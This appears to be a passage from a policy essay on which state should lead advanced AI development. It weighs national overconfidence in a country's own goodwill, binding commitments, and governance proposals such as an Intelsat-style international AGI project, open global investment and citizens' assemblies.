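Now suppose a state's proposals are harmful 25% of the time, but its leaders think the figure is 10%, so they turn down the panel. Foreigners gain an average of 0.5 units from each proposal (0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 10). Another state is a little worse, with 30% harmful proposals, but its leaders know this and accept the panel. Foreigners gain an average of 1.4 units from each of its proposals (0.7 × 2). The second state is the better leader because it judges itself more accurately, even though it is less kind. The example is generous in assuming that both governments care about harm to foreigners as much as the panel does, and that the panel never makes a mistake.

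Strong states often refuse limits. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbors, and the United States rejected the judgment. In 2016 China rejected a tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Both governments said the judges had no authority over the matter. They might have sincerely believed in their own good conduct, but self-interest explains the refusals equally well.

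No study has measured whether governments that overrate their own goodwill accept fewer limits. In the closest experiment, by Huang, Chinese people who learned that foreigners liked China less than they had thought became less supportive of aggressive diplomacy, but only for a while. This is weak support at best, because the experiment tested citizens' beliefs about their country's popularity rather than a government's beliefs about its own goodwill.

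If Americans do overrate their country's goodwill, that would be a reason to discount their praise of it and to expect somewhat worse behavior from an American government with a lead. The same holds for China. One advantage of the United States is that its citizens disagree about its goodwill, and those who doubt it have a reason to press for limits on what their government does abroad.

### Commitments in place of trust

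Limiting the damage a state could do if it had no goodwill makes the case for its lead depend less on that goodwill. Suppose an American lead would be worth +10 to the rest of the world if the United States used it well and −20 if it used it badly. An outsider should then want the lead only if she thinks the chance of it going well is above two-thirds. If binding commitments changed the good outcome to +8, because they slow things down, and the bad one to −5, she should want the lead at any chance above 5/13, or about 38%. An American who puts the chance at 80% and a Brazilian who puts it at 50% would disagree about a lead without commitments but could agree on one with them. The American should also prefer the version with commitments, which is worth 5.4 by her estimate, against 4 without them.

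A commitment can also be evidence of goodwill. Any government can claim to be kind, but one that plans to exploit foreigners loses more than a kind one does by letting them block its plans. Refusing to commit is weaker evidence of bad intentions, because a government that overrates its own goodwill may sincerely think limits are unnecessary.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a detailed proposal for a project modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built a global satellite network. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the training of the most advanced AI outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI, would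 need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so any four of the other eight founders could block them.

Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States breaks its word. Every founding government could shut down the project's data centers, half of which would be outside the United States. The project would also encrypt the AI's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

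Under this plan, an American advocate only has to show that at least four of eight allies would object if the United States treated foreigners badly, which is easier to believe than that it would treat them well. But the allies would protect themselves first. Countries that agreed not to train the most advanced AI would share 10% of the equity, and the members would promise not to use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty. Indonesia would get roughly 0.2% of the equity. A board seat would require more than 1% of the investment, so Indonesia would have some income from the project and almost no say in it. Forethought calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it as perhaps the only feasible option.

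*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading ownership through the stock market instead. People, pension funds and governments around the world, including China's, could buy voting shares in the company or companies that develop AGI. The US government would promise not to nationalize them or force foreigners to sell, and some data centers would be abroad to make seizure harder. Bostrom points out that an American government project would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere.

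But shares go to people with money. Bostrom estimates the inequality of global stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92 on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. If an American project gave every citizen an equal stake, the figure would be 0.96, only slightly worse. The US government could also still block the release of products it considered unsafe, so foreign shareholders would have little protection against something like the June order to Anthropic.

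Neither plan binds a state already strong enough to ignore it. Under Forethought's plan, allies would have leverage because some of them make equipment that American chip production needs, but they would have to use it before the lead became commanding. Until then, a government confident of its own goodwill might see no reason to sign.

Britain has a more modest proposal for its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Its Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs both the United States and China.

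Any such agreement needs people to check compliance, and each side has to believe them. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, argues that evaluators engaged by the companies can't reassure a rival government. They want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. Its members would still have national biases, but not all the same one.

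### What the bias does not show

Evidence that Americans overrate the United States doesn't show that China would be a better leader. Chinese citizens' praise of China should be discounted too, and a person who ignored both publics could still compare the two countries' records. Wright, who asked in Nonzero what an extraterrestrial would conclude, wrote that the thought of China reaching transformative AI first didn't comfort him either. He thought Americans had overstated the dangers of a Chinese lead and understated those of an American one.

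The bias also doesn't show that no state should lead. If two countries' corrected scores are 5.5 and 4, and one of them is going to lead anyway, an impartialist should still prefer the one with 5.5. An international project could be worse than leadership by either country. Forethought concedes that such a project would be more bureaucratic than an American one, which could lead to incompetence and so to losing control of the AI. It also concedes that involving more countries could make the project's secrets harder to protect.

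People who want nobody to build superintelligence need a different argument. They can argue that if it is too dangerous for anyone to control, even a perfectly benevolent government should not build it. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls on governments to ban it now instead of waiting for another warning shot.
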